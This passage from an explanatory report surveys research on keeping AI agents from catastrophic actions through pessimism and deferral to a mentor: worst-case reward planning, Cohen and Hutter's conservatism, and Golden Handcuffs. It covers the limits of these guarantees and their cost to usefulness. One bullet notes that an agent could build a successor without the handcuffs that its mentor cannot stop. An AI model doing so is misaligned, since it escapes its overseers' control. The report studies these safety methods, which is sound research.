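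The robot then has to account for that uncertainty when it plans. Suppose it samples reward weights of −10, 0 and +10 for lava. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes average reward would treat lava as neutral and cross it to save time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst of the sampled weights, here −10, so it goes around the lava.

The test used simulated maps that were 5% lava, a catastrophic terrain that the robot's designer had forgotten and the robot had never encountered. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate indicator for each terrain. It did about as well with only 50 raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava. These results come from a small artificial world.

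Planning for the worst case requires a reference point, because rewards only have meaning relative to one another. If the designers set all features of one action to zero, its value is zero under every possible reward function. The robot will then choose it over any alternative that has a negative value under even one of them. Comparing rewards with those of typical behaviour on the training map gave the best results.

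### Preparing for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case planning to whole models of the world. Their agent gives each possible model a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. It then builds a set of models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across that set. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

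Suppose *E* is an event that has never happened. One possible model is a "doomed" copy of the true world, which is identical until *E* happens and gives zero reward forever after. The two models make the same predictions until *E* happens, so data collected before then cannot lower the copy's probability relative to the true world's. If β is high enough to include the copy, causing *E* has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will do something else or ask the mentor.

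Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause *E* is at most

(1 − β) / (initial probability of the doomed copy)

If the copy starts with a probability of one in a million, limiting this risk to 1% requires a β of 99.999999%. At 95%, the formula gives a limit of 50,000, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The designers don't have to describe *E* or even think of it, provided a computer could check for it within the limits they set on the agent's models.

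The agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and consults it less and less often, though the proof doesn't establish how long this takes. The agent can also do better. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time. The main drawback is that the required calculations are far too slow for any realistic set of models.

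### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar result with a simpler agent. It maximizes expected reward as usual, and its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it considers it possible to receive −*L*, where *L* is very large. Once it has come to expect good rewards, it sees little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose, hence the name. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

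The agent's initial beliefs favour simplicity in a precise way. It gives each possible world a weight of about 2^(−*k*), where *k* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that world. Some of these programs describe a world that goes on as usual until *E* happens and then pays −*L* forever. If the agent gives this outcome a probability *p*, its expected value is at most

1 − (*L* + 1)*p*

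This falls to −1 when *p* = 2/(*L* + 1). So if the agent assigns an action a one in a million chance of leading to ruin, an *L* of about 2 million is enough to stop the agent from taking it.

Let K(*E*) be the length of the shortest program that can check the agent's history, including its latest action, for *E*. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

*L* ≥ 2^(K(*E*) + *C*)

where *C* is a fixed constant, the agent never triggers *E* until one of its mentors has. Every extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required *L*.

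The learner with a preference for simplicity settled on the table of 1s because specifying the bad cell takes about 20 bits. Under Ebtekar and Cohen's beliefs, the same 20 bits leave the idea "everything is ruined once somebody takes action 90 in situation 412" with roughly a millionth of the weight of the idea that nothing special happens. That weight is too small to matter when estimating what action 90 is probably worth, but an agent with a large enough *L* will avoid the action because of it. So a preference for simplicity can make an agent avoid a catastrophe even though it also prevents the agent from predicting it.

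However, the agent treats action 90 as about as risky as any other untried cell, and it avoids each of these cells until a mentor tries it.

The mentor has an easier job than the person in *Trial without Error*, who had to recognize every action that would lead to a catastrophe. Here the mentor only has to know something safe to do. But the guarantee leaves out several kinds of catastrophe:

- Some events take too many bits to describe. "Destroys data that nobody can restore" is short in English, but a program would have to recognize it from the agent's raw record of actions and observations. If that takes 1,000 bits, *L* has to exceed 10³⁰¹.
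- A mentor may already have caused the event. The guarantee then weakens with each repetition. If *L* is 64 times the required minimum, the agent could itself cause the event from its eighth occurrence onwards.
- The agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor who then takes over from the original agent may be powerless to stop the new one.

The agent also cannot be computed exactly, and nobody has yet tested an approximation. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks approximate this kind of reasoning well enough for developers to adapt existing training methods.

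### Dangers that look familiar

All of these methods depend on the catastrophe looking unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues drop the assumption of local generalization and prove what happens when it doesn't. Suppose the situations again fall into 10,000 sections. The mentor takes action 1 in one section and action 0 in all the others, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. This policy is about as simple as a policy can be, and the agent knows that it has this form. With 1,000 questions in a million steps, the agent has at most about a 10% chance of asking in the special section. If it doesn't ask there, it still spends about 100 steps in that section without knowing that the section is special, and it almost certainly takes a fatal action. As runs get longer, the probability of a catastrophe approaches 100% if the share of steps on which the agent asks approaches zero.

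The special section is an isolated catastrophe in this report's sense. The agent has seen the mentor take action 0 in situations on both sides of the section, so it has no reason to ask the mentor.

The same weakness appeared in the lava experiment. In one version, a classifier labelled each patch of ground as dirt, grass or target, and the robot received only the labels. The robot did worse at avoiding lava in this version. The classifier had no label for lava, so it sometimes labelled lava as "target", and the robot's input then contained nothing unusual to trigger caution. Disagreement within an ensemble is limited as a warning sign for a similar reason, because models that share an error give the same wrong output.

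Plaut and colleagues consider spots on an X-ray, where spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would place two very different cases close together. They argue that a better description would place the cases far apart, and that the agent only needs a way to tell how far a new case is from earlier ones, not the description itself. But the agent must still get that distance measure from somewhere, and the measure can separate the two spots only if it reflects the jump in risk. They also note that their proof requires the agent to measure these distances perfectly, while reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem.

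A developer could describe situations in more detail, so that the server running a hospital ward's alarms looks different from other servers and the agent asks before restarting it. But each added detail also makes harmless situations look new. In the table of questions above, describing each situation with ten numbers instead of one raises the share of steps on which the agent asks from 3% to 53%.

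No description helps if the mentor is unaware of the danger too, like the hosts who never ask their guests about allergies.

### What caution costs

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They expect the robot will eventually have to ask its designer about such cases.

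The loss of usefulness could be largest for the most capable systems. An agent with Golden Handcuffs would never be the first to send ten million personal messages in an hour, even without evidence that this is dangerous. For the same reason, it would never be the first to do something useful that its mentors can't do, if that thing is simple enough to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more adventurous mentors could help, as long as someone can establish that they are safe.

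Mentors also have to do a lot of work before the agent can act alone. At the beginning every step is new, and the theorem implies a minimum period of supervision. Its length depends on how many more bits it takes to describe the events being guarded against than to describe the event "another step has begun". If the difference is 20 bits, mentors must handle at least the first 6,500 or so steps. At 30 bits the minimum is about 2.4 million steps, and at 40 it is about 1.2 billion. The expected number of steps on which the agent hands over for safety is finite, so their share approaches zero, but the bound on that number grows in proportion to *L*.

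More pessimism isn't always better. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which always planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Developers therefore have to choose how probable the agent must consider a disaster before it plans around it. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are needed to find out whether any threshold makes the agent both safe enough and useful enough for real tasks.
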